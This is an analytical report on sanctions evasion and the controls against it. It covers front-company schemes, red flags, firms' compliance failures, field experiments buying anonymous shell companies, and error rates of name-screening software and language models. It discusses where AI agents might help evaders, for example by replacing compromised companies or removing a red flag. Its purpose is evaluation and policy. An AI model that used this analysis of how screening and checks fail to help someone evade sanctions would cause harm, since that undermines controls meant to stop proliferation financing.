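The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) collects cases from member countries, including one in which a single network allegedly used more than 250 front companies. In May 2020, US authorities unsealed charges against more than 30 people accused of working for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. Prosecutors say the defendants used these companies to get American banks to process at least $2.5 billion in illegal payments.

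When a trading partner became suspicious of one company, the defendants allegedly created another. They put coded references in their messages so that headquarters could track which company had paid for what. They also wrote false destinations and end users on contracts and invoices.

Of all the schemes in the sanctions records, this one seems best suited to AI agents, which could help keep the stories of 250 companies consistent and replace a compromised company sooner. But each company also needed a bank willing to open an account, and the network stationed people in several countries to run covert branches of the Foreign Trade Bank.

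Companies that one network sets up in bulk also tend to share details, such as addresses. Ayres and Tsering report that in June 2024 BIS began adding Hong Kong addresses themselves to the Entity List because so many shell companies were registered there. In a UAE case that FATF describes, five companies shared an address, tended to change their trade names just before inspections, and did too little visible business to explain the money passing through their accounts. The authorities froze 42 accounts holding about $18 million.

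### Goods for Russia

The United States and its allies keep a list of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs most, such as chips and machine-tool parts. According to Ayres and Tsering, Chinese firms made 49 percent of the listed goods that China exported to Russia in 2023, and Western-owned factories in China made another 16 percent. China does not apply most American export controls, so a Chinese manufacturer selling its own parts to Russia often doesn't need to deceive anyone. More convincing forged documents would matter mainly for the smaller share that Western companies make outside China and sell to intermediaries.

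Russian buyers have had more trouble paying. In August 2024, after the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's war effort, Chinese banks cancelled or paused so many transactions that trade between China and Russia dropped sharply for three weeks. Commissions on payments rose as high as 12 percent that year. Sanctioned Russian banks later got around the threat by setting up a network called the "China Track", which nets payments in both directions against each other and reportedly charges as little as 0.5 to 1 percent.

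Exporters also adapt. In a Portuguese case reported by FATF, a company tried in 2022 to send motors suitable for drones to a retailer in Kazakhstan through a freight forwarder in the UAE. It dropped the sale when officials asked about the destination. In 2023, it exported other security and defence goods, probably to Russia, through Serbia and Hong Kong.

### Which red flags appeared

US agencies publish red flags partly to help sellers notice suspicious deals. *Red Flags in Real Cases* (Esau, 2023) compares these red flags with ten US prosecutions involving Russia and several other investigations. Esau wrote it for the Wisconsin Project, a Washington non-profit that studies arms proliferation. Most of the case details come from indictments and were still allegations at the time.

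Esau discusses 27 red flags and illustrates 21 of them with at least one of the ten cases. The examples for the other six come from elsewhere. The table gives a selection.

| Red flag | Where it appeared | What a seller or bank could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is on an official list | An Estonian trader ordered under his own name | The name with the Entity List |
| Company recently changed its name | The same trader's company, after BIS listed it | The register's older entries |
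| No real office | A Malaysian "end user" whose only marked premises were an empty room | The address with a site visit |
| Order resembles one already refused | A Greek contractor approached a seller that had turned down his Russian contact | The order with the seller's own records |
| Payment from a third country | A UAE company paid for repairs to equipment that went to Germany | The payment with the shipping papers |
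| Freight forwarder is the final recipient | Aircraft brakes addressed to a forwarder in the Maldives | The recipient's business with the goods |
| Product does not suit the stated use | "Space" parts suitable only for military aircraft or missiles | The stated use with the specifications |
| Buyer acquires ships for no clear reason | Only outside the ten cases: a Turkish tanker owner | The purchases with the buyer's usual business |
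| Buyer declines help with the product | Only outside the ten cases: a Bulgarian chip customer | The refusal with normal practice |

Esau omitted some official flags because there was no clear example of them, and does not name them. FATF's list of 78 risk indicators gives some idea of which ones might be missing. None of Esau's examples involves a customer whose internet address contradicts its stated location, a spoofed email address, a ship that keeps changing its flag, or a request for a letter of credit before the customer has an account. These things may still have happened. A customer's internet address, for instance, would be in a bank's logs but might never appear in an indictment.

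The match between red flags and enforcement cases is also limited evidence that the flags work. Officials write red flags by studying earlier cases, so later cases are likely to match them. The comparison does not measure how often lawful orders raise the same flags.

That second gap matters because a flag can be common among illicit orders and still mostly pick out lawful ones. Suppose that one order in a thousand is illicit, and that 60 percent of illicit orders but only 5 percent of lawful ones pass through a common transit country. Out of 100,000 orders, 60 illicit and 4,995 lawful ones would raise the flag, so only about 1.2 percent of the flagged orders would be illicit. If a second, independent flag had the same rates, 36 illicit and about 250 lawful orders would raise both, and the illicit share would rise to about 13 percent. FATF warns that a single indicator may not justify suspicion.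 An AI agent could therefore help an evader without producing a perfect cover story, since removing one of two flags might be enough to put an order back among thousands of lawful ones.

Fairly simple checks stopped some of the orders. When the Estonian trader used his own name, the distributor sent him a picture of his entry on the Entity List, and he cancelled. Another supplier held back part of an order because the buyer had not answered questions about how the goods would be used. A Florida-based buyer of aircraft parts gave up on one order after he got an automated notice about end use, and told a colleague not to write to the supplier again.

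An AI agent would probably have handled the notice and the questions better, and it would have been less likely to put a listed name on an order form. But it could not have furnished the empty room in Malaysia or made missile parts suitable for a space station.

### When a firm's own controls fail

Penalty cases also show how a firm's existing controls can fail. Apple paid OFAC $466,912 in 2019 after hosting apps from SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian company on the sanctions list. According to OFAC, Apple's screening software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple also had the name of the company's sanctioned owner on file as an account administrator, but it screened only the names of developers.

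The problem at Vorago Technologies, a Texas chipmaker, was how staff reviewed a sale. Esau recounts that the company sold radiation-hardened memory worth $125,000 to a Bulgarian customer in 2015. The man negotiating the purchase gave one intended use after another, including robotics, heavy machinery and car engines, although such chips are generally too expensive for cars. The customer then turned down a Vorago executive's offer to come and oversee assembly, and sent the goods on to Russia. BIS later brought a case against Vorago. No list or software would have helped much, because Vorago's staff already had the relevant facts.

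Two larger settlements involved failures of management. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and to pay BIS about $95 million. It had sold to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, under another organisation's name, and its compliance staff screened that name. According to the Justice Department, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the other name in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters.

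In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS about $252 million over chipmaking equipment it had shipped through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC was on the Entity List, and Applied Materials knew who its customer was. The company seems to have misjudged whether the sales needed a licence. No outsider had to fool it with forged documents, so AI agents working for the buyer would have made little difference.

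Banks make similar mistakes. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws on reviews of more than 150 of the British financial firms it supervises. It describes lapses at two banks that evaders could benefit from without doing anything clever. At one, a broken data feed between two internal systems let payments go unscreened for an extended period, until an internal review found the fault. At the other, analysts under pressure to meet targets skipped a required escalation and approved salary payments connected with a sanctioned person's ships.

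### How late firms report breaches

According to the FCA, 35 percent of the suspected breaches that firms reported to it in 2025 concerned activity from earlier years, down from 48 percent in 2024. Firms took an average of 116 days to report a suspected breach after identifying it, compared with 120 days in 2024.

The reporting delay could account for most of the 35 percent, so the figure does not prove that many breaches go undetected for years. If breaches were spread evenly over time, and firms spotted each one at once but took 116 days to report it, about 32 percent of each year's reports would concern the previous year. The same calculation gives about 33 percent for 2024, but the actual figure was 48 percent, so firms probably reported more old breaches that year. The figures cannot include breaches that no firm has noticed.

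A reporting delay of nearly four months matters more in a payments network than for a warehouse full of servers. By the time the authorities hear about a suspicious company, its owners may have emptied the account and started using another. Agents that set up replacements faster would make late reports even less useful.

### What recurs, and what differs from chip smuggling

Evaders use intermediaries under every sanctions regime. Iran's oil passes through front companies in Hong Kong, Russian buyers use freight forwarders in the Gulf, and chip smugglers use distributors in Malaysia. Hidden ownership is just as common. In a French case that FATF describes, a man owned two companies that supplied a Russian arms firm. He had his wife appointed manager of one of them less than a month before the United States sanctioned him.

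False descriptions of goods are the other constant in these records. Indian customs officers seized a falsely declared shipment to Pakistan of industrial pressure vessels, which can be used to make missile motors. UAE officials stopped a shipment of controlled inverters after noticing that its papers contradicted each other, then found that the supposed seller mainly traded in nuts.

Sanctions work relies more on lists, but screening against them seldom finds a match. Among British firms that told the FCA they ran automated or repeat screening, 95 percent had found no sanctioned client since 2022, and 98 percent had found no sanctioned party in a payment. Some of these firms may have had no sanctioned customers, and others may have missed them.

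Ships also leave evidence that servers do not. In February 2024, Cambodia seized a vessel carrying 12,000 tons of North Korean coal. The ship had switched off its tracking signal near North Korea and then broadcast that it was at anchor while still moving. Another government had warned Cambodia about the ship.

The most important difference is the need to move money repeatedly. A smuggler who sells 50 servers has to collect payment only once. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange ByBit in February 2025, and Ayres and Tsering report that hauls of this size are becoming too large even for professional launderers to convert into ordinary money.

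Each repeated payment gives a bank another chance to notice something suspicious. If each payment had a 0.5 percent chance of raising suspicion, independently of the others, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of 200 payments would do so. Real payments are not independent, since a bank that has accepted a customer's explanation once may well accept it again. But a later payment can also expose an earlier one. One British bank's monitoring system raised an alert on a repeat payment between the same two parties, and the bank found that it was for controlled goods bound for Russia. Staff then checked earlier payments and found a similar one that had passed screening because a logistics company in a third country hid the destination.

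An evader can escape that history by switching to a new company, as the Foreign Trade Bank's staff allegedly did whenever a partner grew suspicious. AI agents could make switching easier, but the new company would still need a bank account and would lack the trading record that made the old one believable.

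## Field experiments with sellers of shell companies

An evader who has to replace a compromised company often uses a corporate service provider, a firm that files the paperwork to create companies for clients and may also supply directors and an address. FATF's rules require these firms to identify each company's beneficial owner.

They do not always do so. In December 2009, Thai forces found 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran on a cargo plane in Bangkok. As Findley, Nielson and Sharman recount in their book *Global Shell Games*, a New Zealand shell company had hired the plane. The company's only director worked at a Burger King in Auckland and signed company documents for $15 each. When the book came out in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the deal.

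The three political scientists had by then tested how easily a stranger could obtain a shell company. Their experiments come closest to a measured human baseline for any step in an evasion scheme. They measured one small step, getting a firm to offer a company without asking for proof of the buyer's identity.

### How the experiment worked

The first round ran from about 2010 to 2012. Many countries do not license company-formation firms, so no complete list existed. The researchers made their own by searching the web for providers in every country. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's working paper, also called *Global Shell Games*, gives the total as 3,773 firms. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 505 in offshore financial centres and 1,039 in developing countries.

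The researchers then posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed the firms to ask for a company. The consultants said they wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. They asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm required.

The low-risk consultants came from eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. Others either came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or came from countries associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails from low-risk consultants mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so a difference in how firms answered two kinds of email should be due to the emails, not the firms.

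To avoid detection, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017, *Anonymous shell companies*) learned what a normal enquiry looked like by interviewing dozens of providers and attending trade conferences. They wrote 33 versions of their enquiry email in case firms forwarded them to one another, and waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again.

Two people coded each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled any disagreement. A fully compliant firm asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, usually a passport. A partly compliant firm asked for some identification but did not require certification. A non-compliant firm was willing to form the company without any identification. The remaining firms refused the business or did not answer.

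A university ethics board cleared the study, although it involved deceiving thousands of firms. The researchers argued that asking firms whether they broke the rules would not reveal the truth. They did not buy any companies, because signing legal documents under a false name would have been a crime. They also deleted the firms' names. They estimated that each reply took a firm three to five minutes, so the 2,781 replies would have taken between 140 and 230 hours in total. Any new test would have to justify its own burden on firms.

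### Replies in the two rounds

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 7,146 approaches in the first round, compared with 7,466 in the working paper. Firms did not answer 4,365 of them and refused 747. They asked for identification, certified or not, in 1,418 cases and for none in the other 616, which were 8.6 percent of all approaches and 22 percent of replies.

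Some of the firms that had ignored every earlier email might have been avoiding a suspicious customer. To check, the researchers sent them a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business and helping customers. More than 90 percent ignored this one too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

The second round, in 2020 and 2021, consisted of about 5,400 approaches. This time 10 percent led to an offer without identification. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent of approaches, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. (The published percentages for this round add up to 101.1, so at least one is slightly off.)

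Findley and colleagues suggest that buying an untraceable company may have become easier, but they put little weight on the change. The rise from 8.6 to 10 percent is about 2.6 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce if every email were an independent trial. But firms received more than one email each, and the second list came from a more thorough search of an industry that had changed in the meantime. The result also depends on which responses are counted. Firms that asked for no identification or only for uncertified copies accounted for about 19 percent of approaches in both rounds.

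It therefore seems safer to conclude that a decade of reform did not make shell companies noticeably harder to get. The main reform was the public register of beneficial owners, but the early registers did not require proof, and Britain's included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

### The Dodgy Shopping Count

The researchers measure a buyer's effort with the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of approaches a buyer must make to get one offer that requires no identification. It equals one divided by the non-compliance rate. The counts above give a value of 11.6 for the first round, and the 10 percent rate gives 10 for the second. Silence, refusal and a request for any identification all count as failures for the buyer, because none of them produces an untraceable company.

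Individual buyers could need far more or fewer approaches than the average. If each approach has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that ten all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance of at least one offer. Seven approaches give a slightly better than even chance, but it takes 29 to reach 95 percent.

These figures assume that replies are independent. This is roughly true if a buyer picks firms at random from the researchers' worldwide list, but a real buyer might well look in only one country, where firms share the same laws and regulator. Suppose that firms in half of all countries make such offers 20 percent of the time and firms in the other half never do. A buyer who chose one country at random and approached firms only there would still have a 10 percent chance of an offer on the first approach. But the chance of getting at least one offer from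 ten approaches would be only 45 percent, and it could never exceed 50 percent, however many firms the buyer approached.

Real countries did differ this much. In eight of the countries that received at least 25 approaches in the first round, including the Cayman Islands, Jersey and Denmark, no firm offered to sell a company without requiring identification.

Independence can also fail because of what the buyer does. A badly judged email would put off many firms for the same reason, and firms that told each other about the buyer might all stop answering. Writing to the same firm twice adds little if the firm has a fixed policy. But a buyer who noticed which kinds of firm agreed could concentrate on those and need fewer approaches than the average.

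### Rich countries and offshore centres

The researchers' most surprising finding was that offshore centres followed the rules better than rich countries did. In the first round, the Dodgy Shopping Count was about 25 in offshore centres and 12 in developing countries. For OECD countries, the working paper gives 7.8 and the 2022 paper about 10, probably because the later figure includes a large separate sample of American firms, few of which replied.

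American firms answered only 660 of 2,996 approaches, probably because many serve only domestic customers. Of those answers, 274, or 42 percent, required no identification.

Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens asked for certified documents in 36.5 percent of cases, compared with less than 14 percent in OECD countries and 9.6 percent in developing countries. They suggest that small jurisdictions had more to lose, because FATF could blacklist them and their economies depended on forming companies. The results from poorer countries also make it hard to blame weak enforcement in rich countries on the cost of enforcement.

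A country's laws are a poor predictor of how its firms behave. Allred and colleagues compared firms' behaviour with the grades FATF gives governments. The grade for beneficial ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation, and two other relevant grades explained almost none. Findley and colleagues used a broader index of financial regulation, which explained 17 percent of the variation between jurisdictions. An evaluator therefore could not estimate how hard this step is from a country's laws, or assume that a result from one country holds in another.

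### How little the customer's profile mattered

FATF expects firms to examine risky customers more closely. The table shows how often different customers received an offer without identification, based on counts from the first round. The working paper analyses the American sample separately from an international one, which included only 63 American firms.

| Customer or message | International: offers / approaches | Approaches per offer | United States: offers / approaches | Approaches per offer |
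|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk consultant | 97 / 1,118 | 11.5 | 92 / 829 | 9.0 |
| Corruption risk | 38 / 429 | 11.3 | 54 / 533 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 23 / 425 | 18.5 | 32 / 557 | 17.4 |
| Low-risk, offers to pay extra | 23 / 381 | 16.6 | Not tested | |
| Low-risk, mentions the US tax authority | Not tested | | 42 / 553 | 13.2 |

A consultant from a country known for corruption, who worked in government procurement and wanted secrecy, was offered shell companies about as often as a Norwegian. Firms were more careful with the profile that suggested terrorism, but it still received 55 offers. Mentioning that the US tax authority enforced disclosure reduced offers from American firms, but mentioning FATF made no clear difference anywhere.

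The working paper concludes that many firms will break the rules for money, which seems too strong. When the consultant offered to pay extra, requests for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent of approaches. But offers to set up a company without identification also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The extra money may have deterred some careful firms without persuading any others to break the rules.

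If firms hardly react to an obviously risky customer, an AI agent would gain little by writing a more persuasive email. Going by the international figures, a perfect rewrite that made the terrorism profile look like the low-risk one would save about seven approaches for each offer received, while rewriting the corruption profile the same way would save none. An agent's main advantage would be writing to many more firms and sorting their answers, which would substantially lower the cost of a whole scheme only if this step made up a large part of it.

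The experiment did not test whether the quality of the writing mattered. The researchers deliberately put two language mistakes into emails from consultants whose first language was not English, to make the emails look authentic. Nobody knows whether flawless emails would have received more offers or looked like a mass mailing.

### The companion study of banks

The researchers also ran a similar experiment on banks, reported in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021). Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so they used real companies and told no lies, although they did not mention that the enquiries were research. They registered companies in places with different reputations, including Australia, the British Virgin Islands and Bangladesh, and set up a trust in Pakistan to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Research assistants then requested corporate accounts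 from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms.

The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. In most cases, a company's home country and the wording of its email had little effect on whether a bank offered an account or asked who owned the company. Emails from the Pakistani trust and emails demanding secrecy drew more refusals and more often went unanswered, but banks that stayed interested did not check these customers more thoroughly. The amount of business the company reported, from $500,000 to $30 million, also had no significant effect.

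Before the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be much more sensitive to risk. In a summary of the published article, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that banks follow fixed routines and do not weigh up each customer.

Another explanation is that the emails come too early to reveal much. A bank might send every enquirer the same list of documents and consider the risk only when the application arrives. The researchers planned to test this by opening accounts and moving money between them, but their published findings concern the email replies.

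About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not make clear that the documents had to belong to the actual owner. For someone setting up a front company, a passport from the person writing the email or from a hired director might have been enough. Stricter checks for forged passports would not fix this, because a genuine passport could still belong to the wrong person.

There is no reliable Dodgy Shopping Count for banks. The 2022 paper, which combines the bank study with the second round on shell companies, gives the overall non-compliance rate as 4 percent in the text and 7.3 percent in a table.

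### What an AI evaluation could borrow

In most tests of AI models, a grader judges whether an answer looks convincing. In these experiments, real firms decided whether to offer a company, without knowing that they were being studied. An evaluator could use the same design and randomise who writes the emails, for example by comparing an AI agent, a person working alone and a person with an AI system. The difference between the two human groups would directly measure uplift. Approaches per offer would be a convenient unit, because multiplying it by the cost of an approach gives the cost per offer.

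Such a test would need about 700 approaches in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 15 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent would take more than 3,800 in each group. A test with only a few dozen emails could detect only a very large effect.

The unit also leaves out some of the time and money involved. The researchers did not report how long it took to write to a firm and handle its answer, so there is no human baseline in hours or dollars. The number of replies may reflect the work better than the number of emails, since most emails went unanswered and needed at most a reminder. In the first round, a buyer would have had to read about 4.5 replies for each offer that required no identification.

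After receiving an offer, the buyer still has to pay and complete the forms, and may have to pass the company register's own identity checks, before having a working company with a bank account. Some evidence suggests that firms stand by their initial answers. In an earlier audit that Allred and colleagues describe, Sharman followed 45 firms to the final step and formed three companies, and no provider changed its answer. But the sample was small, and Sharman formed the companies under a real name.

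Both rounds predate capable AI agents, and nobody appears to have published a third round. The 10 percent rate comes from firms' responses to emails in 2020 and 2021, when a plausible enquiry had usually taken a person some effort to write. Firms that now receive large numbers of machine-written enquiries may ignore more of them, or may use software that answers them all.

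## Tests of screening and classification systems

An evader who has obtained a company usually needs a bank account for it, and the bank screens the names of the company and its owners before opening one. Regulators and researchers have tested this screening often enough to publish error rates. There is much less evidence on how well software classifies goods for export control.

### How software compares names

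Screening software computes many of its similarity scores from edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one name into the other. Dividing that number by the length of the longer name, subtracting the result from one and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (identical).

The listed names used in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), include Havin Bank Limited. Changing this to "Haven Bank Limited", which would be a different bank, takes one substitution in 18 characters, so the pair scores about 94. Shortening it to "Havin Bank Ltd" takes four deletions and scores about 78, although the bank is the same. At a threshold of 85, the software would flag the wrong bank and miss the right one. It would flag both at a threshold of 75 and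 neither at 95.

Software can avoid some of these mistakes by ignoring word order, comparing how names sound, or spelling out abbreviations before it compares names. OFAC's own search tool combines two spelling measures with a phonetic one. These refinements improve the scores, but a bank still has to choose a threshold.

### Why nearly all alerts are false

Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. Its software flags 75 percent of listed customers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, the software would miss 2.5 listed customers and raise about 10,000 alerts, of which 7.5, or roughly one in 1,300, would be correct. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

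The bank could raise its threshold. If the software then caught 60 percent of listed customers and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the others, analysts would have only about 2,000 alerts to review, but the software would miss four listed customers. At the lower threshold, the bank would have to rely on analysts to stay alert through more than a thousand false matches for each real one. These rates are invented, but any bank with very few listed customers faces much the same choice.

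### What regulators found

Regulators test screening by running names from the sanctions lists through a firm's software, first as written and then with small changes. In FCA test results published in May 2026, 90 percent of alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched the British list exactly, and 75 percent did when names contained small changes, such as minor spelling variations. Both figures improved during the testing.

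The 75 percent may not be a detection rate like the one in the example above, because the FCA refers to "alerts raised", which could mean the share of alerts that were correct. Suppose the FCA had tested 1,000 listed names, and the software had raised 800 alerts, 720 of them correct. The share of correct alerts would be 90 percent, but at least 200 names would have raised no alert. The FCA may instead have meant the share of test names that firms found. Its report doesn't make clear which it meant, or separately give the number of names that raised no alert.

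An older test by the Guernsey Financial Services Commission (2022) is easier to interpret because it reports hits and misses. Customer screening caught 96 percent of exact names and 84 percent of altered ones, while payment screening caught 97 and 94 percent, respectively. These figures come from a small financial centre four years ago, so they are a poor guide to what a large bank's software would catch today.

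Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026), tested sanctions screening at 17 banks and payment firms during 2025. Most did well with exact names, although four did poorly. Only seven firms did well with altered names in customer screening, and only five in payment screening. Firms that had outsourced system maintenance did worse on both exact and altered names. Eight firms did poorly or found nothing when tested on Finland's own list of parties with frozen assets, though that part used only nine names.

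DNB, the Dutch central bank, examined 59 institutions in 2025, including insurers and trust offices, and 15 of them are now fixing problems. In an earlier test of 31 banks and payment firms, DNB found that about a third missed too many listed names. The regulators used different test names and pass marks, so their results cannot be used to rank countries, but most found that small changes to a name made screening worse. *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026*, by AML Analytics, describes similar findings from Gibraltar and from 46 systems in the United Arab Emirates. AML Analytics has an interest in such findings because it sells screening tests, but the Finnish and British results are similar.

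The FCA found that 95 percent of firms with repeat screening had identified no sanctioned customer since 2022. This result is harder to interpret. If ten in every million customers were sanctioned, a firm with 5,000 customers would have a 95 percent chance of having none, so many small firms would find nothing even with perfect software. Finding nothing would be more worrying at a large bank, but the FCA does not break the figure down by firm size.

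The FCA also describes failures that do not involve the similarity score, including incomplete or outdated lists, missing customer details, names that software altered or left out while loading a list, and matching rules that were too narrow. In several cases, firms had to ask their vendor why a whole category of names had raised no alert. Other failures happened after the software raised an alert. More than a quarter of firms took three to five days on average to settle an alert about a customer's name, and one retail bank let money leave an account because staff had not yet restricted it.

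### Language models as name matchers

A language model can use information that edit distance doesn't capture, such as that "Ltd" means "Limited". Allen and Hatfield tested whether this helps by comparing 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with four alternatives each: an identical copy, a plausible variant, a deceptively similar wrong answer and a random one. They used GPT-4o to help write the variants and the deceptive answers. Across a range of realistic thresholds, the larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more true matches.

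The test included no names of individuals, and its names came from ten countries that mainly use the Latin alphabet. Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi names, which Allen and Hatfield describe as the most common on OFAC's lists, are probably harder.

The larger models were also slow, taking about three minutes to make 400 comparisons that conventional methods made in seven thousandths of a second. At the larger models' speed, comparing one new customer with 20,000 listed names would take about two and a half hours. Allen and Hatfield therefore used a conventional method for the easy pairs and sent only the uncertain ones to a model, which cut the running time by 45 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Newer models may be faster, but a bank that screens payments in real time would still have good reason to start with a fast conventional filter.

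### OpenSanctions Pairs

The largest public test, *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), uses records from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists and other public registers into one database. The benchmark contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. Its labels come from years of decisions by the organisation's analysts about whether two records describe the same person or company.

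Software selects pairs that share some feature, such as part of a name or an identity number, and the analysts then judge whether each pair matches. The non-matches among the selected pairs tend to be difficult. In one pair, two men on a Pakistani list have the same name and country but different identity numbers and fathers. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher, which combines 18 measures of similarity, scored them at 0.98 out of 1.

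Smith and colleagues compared this rule-based matcher with nine language models on samples of up to about 10,000 pairs. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches found). The table shows F1 and the two kinds of error for the matcher and five of the models. The last column is calculated from the published error counts.

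| Matcher | F1 | Real matches missed | Non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 1.3% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

The old matcher missed fewer real matches than any model in the table, because OpenSanctions had set it to catch nearly everything and leave analysts to reject the false matches. The models were better at rejecting false matches. Smith and colleagues' own error rates therefore don't support their suggestion that the improvement in F1 would let fewer sanctioned parties through. Some of the differences in miss rates are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 Pro judged only 800 pairs, so its 1.3 percent miss rate represents about eight mistakes.

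A high F1 score is easy to get on this dataset because 77 percent of the pairs are real matches. A program that called every pair a match would score 87 percent. About a third of the pairs are linked records, such as a politician's term in office, that OpenSanctions merged automatically after matching the people. All of these pairs are matches. If GPT-4o got all of them right, it missed about 1.6 percent of the remaining matches, compared with 0.9 percent of all matches.

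Real matches would make up a much smaller share of a bank's alerts than of the test set. If GPT-4o had the same error rates on the 10,000 alerts in the example above, it would pass about 400 to analysts, and seven or eight of those would be real matches. Precision would fall from 99 percent to less than 2 percent. Even so, analysts would have 96 percent fewer alerts to read, and the model would wrongly clear a real match only about once in every 15 such batches.

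Most of the models' errors came from failing to match names written in different scripts or from treating small clerical discrepancies as proof that two people were different. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

OpenSanctions now uses language models on its own records. One model proposes a decision, another looks for reasons to reject it, and a person settles any disagreement, according to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). Models correctly separated two Austrian local politicians whose records scored 0.97 on similarity but named different villages. However, models have had trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

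### Clearing alerts on Turkish names

An analyst has to decide both whether two records match and whether there is enough evidence to clear the alert under the bank's written policy. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether models that a bank can run on its own computers could apply such a policy. Huyut registered the hypotheses and analysis before running the main experiment.

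The watch list contained 7,103 entries for individuals on the British and EU lists. Huyut created 12,200 artificial customers, 1,200 of whom represented listed people. Some of these appeared under their exact names and others under an alias, a Turkish spelling, a different word order or a name with typing errors. Half had a birth date that matched the list, and the rest had a small discrepancy that analysts were supposed to ignore under the policy. The other 11,000 customers included people who shared a listed person's name but not their birth date, people who had a listed person's birth date and a similar surname, and a general population.

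Conventional name matching found 1,117 of the 1,200 listed people. It found every exact name and alias, but only 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names and 90.5 percent of the Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. Huyut then added embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that software can compare them across scripts. This raised the rates for the Turkish spellings to 74 and 96 percent.

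Three models and several simple rules then handled the alerts. The most useful rule cleared a customer only if their birth date conflicted with the one on the list. The table shows the results for alerts from conventional matching.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, as registered | After correction (of 1,097) | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 0 | 135.5 |
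| Birth-date rule | 1.8% | 0 | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.9% | 21 | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 24 | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 17 | 0.6 |

Correcting a data error reversed the study's main safety result. Huyut had planned to call a model safe if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points worse than the rule's, allowing for statistical uncertainty. All three models passed at first, but Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed people it should have been certain to catch. The program that created the small date discrepancies had given 21 listed people birth dates that really did conflict with the list. The rule had correctly cleared those it was tested on, but the analysis had counted them as misses. With these cases removed, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test.

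The models made different mistakes. Deepseek-v4.1-flash mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy forbade this. Gemma-4-31b tended to read variants of a name as different names. Qwen3.8-flash-next usually described the evidence correctly and then cleared the customer anyway, so an analyst who read only its explanation might not have noticed the error.

Huyut suggests having a rule compare birth dates and a model judge only the names, but did not test this combination. It seems sensible, since most of the work the models saved was on customers with a similar surname, whom the rule could not clear. But the rule's perfect score is partly due to the experiment's design, in which no listed person gave a false birth date, though someone with forged papers might.

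Huyut also recommends that people review the alerts a model clears, because a sanctioned customer could be among them. A random sample would rarely include one. In the example of the bank with a million customers, a model that wrongly cleared 2 percent of true hits would clear a sanctioned customer about once in every seven rounds of screening, among nearly 10,000 cleared alerts. Planting artificial listed customers in the queue, as Huyut's experiment did, would show the error rate much sooner.

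Name matching missed 83 listed people, while the models that reviewed its alerts each wrongly cleared at most 25 of the listed people it found. A bank with many Turkish customers would therefore probably gain more from improving its matching than from choosing a better model to review alerts.

### Classifying goods

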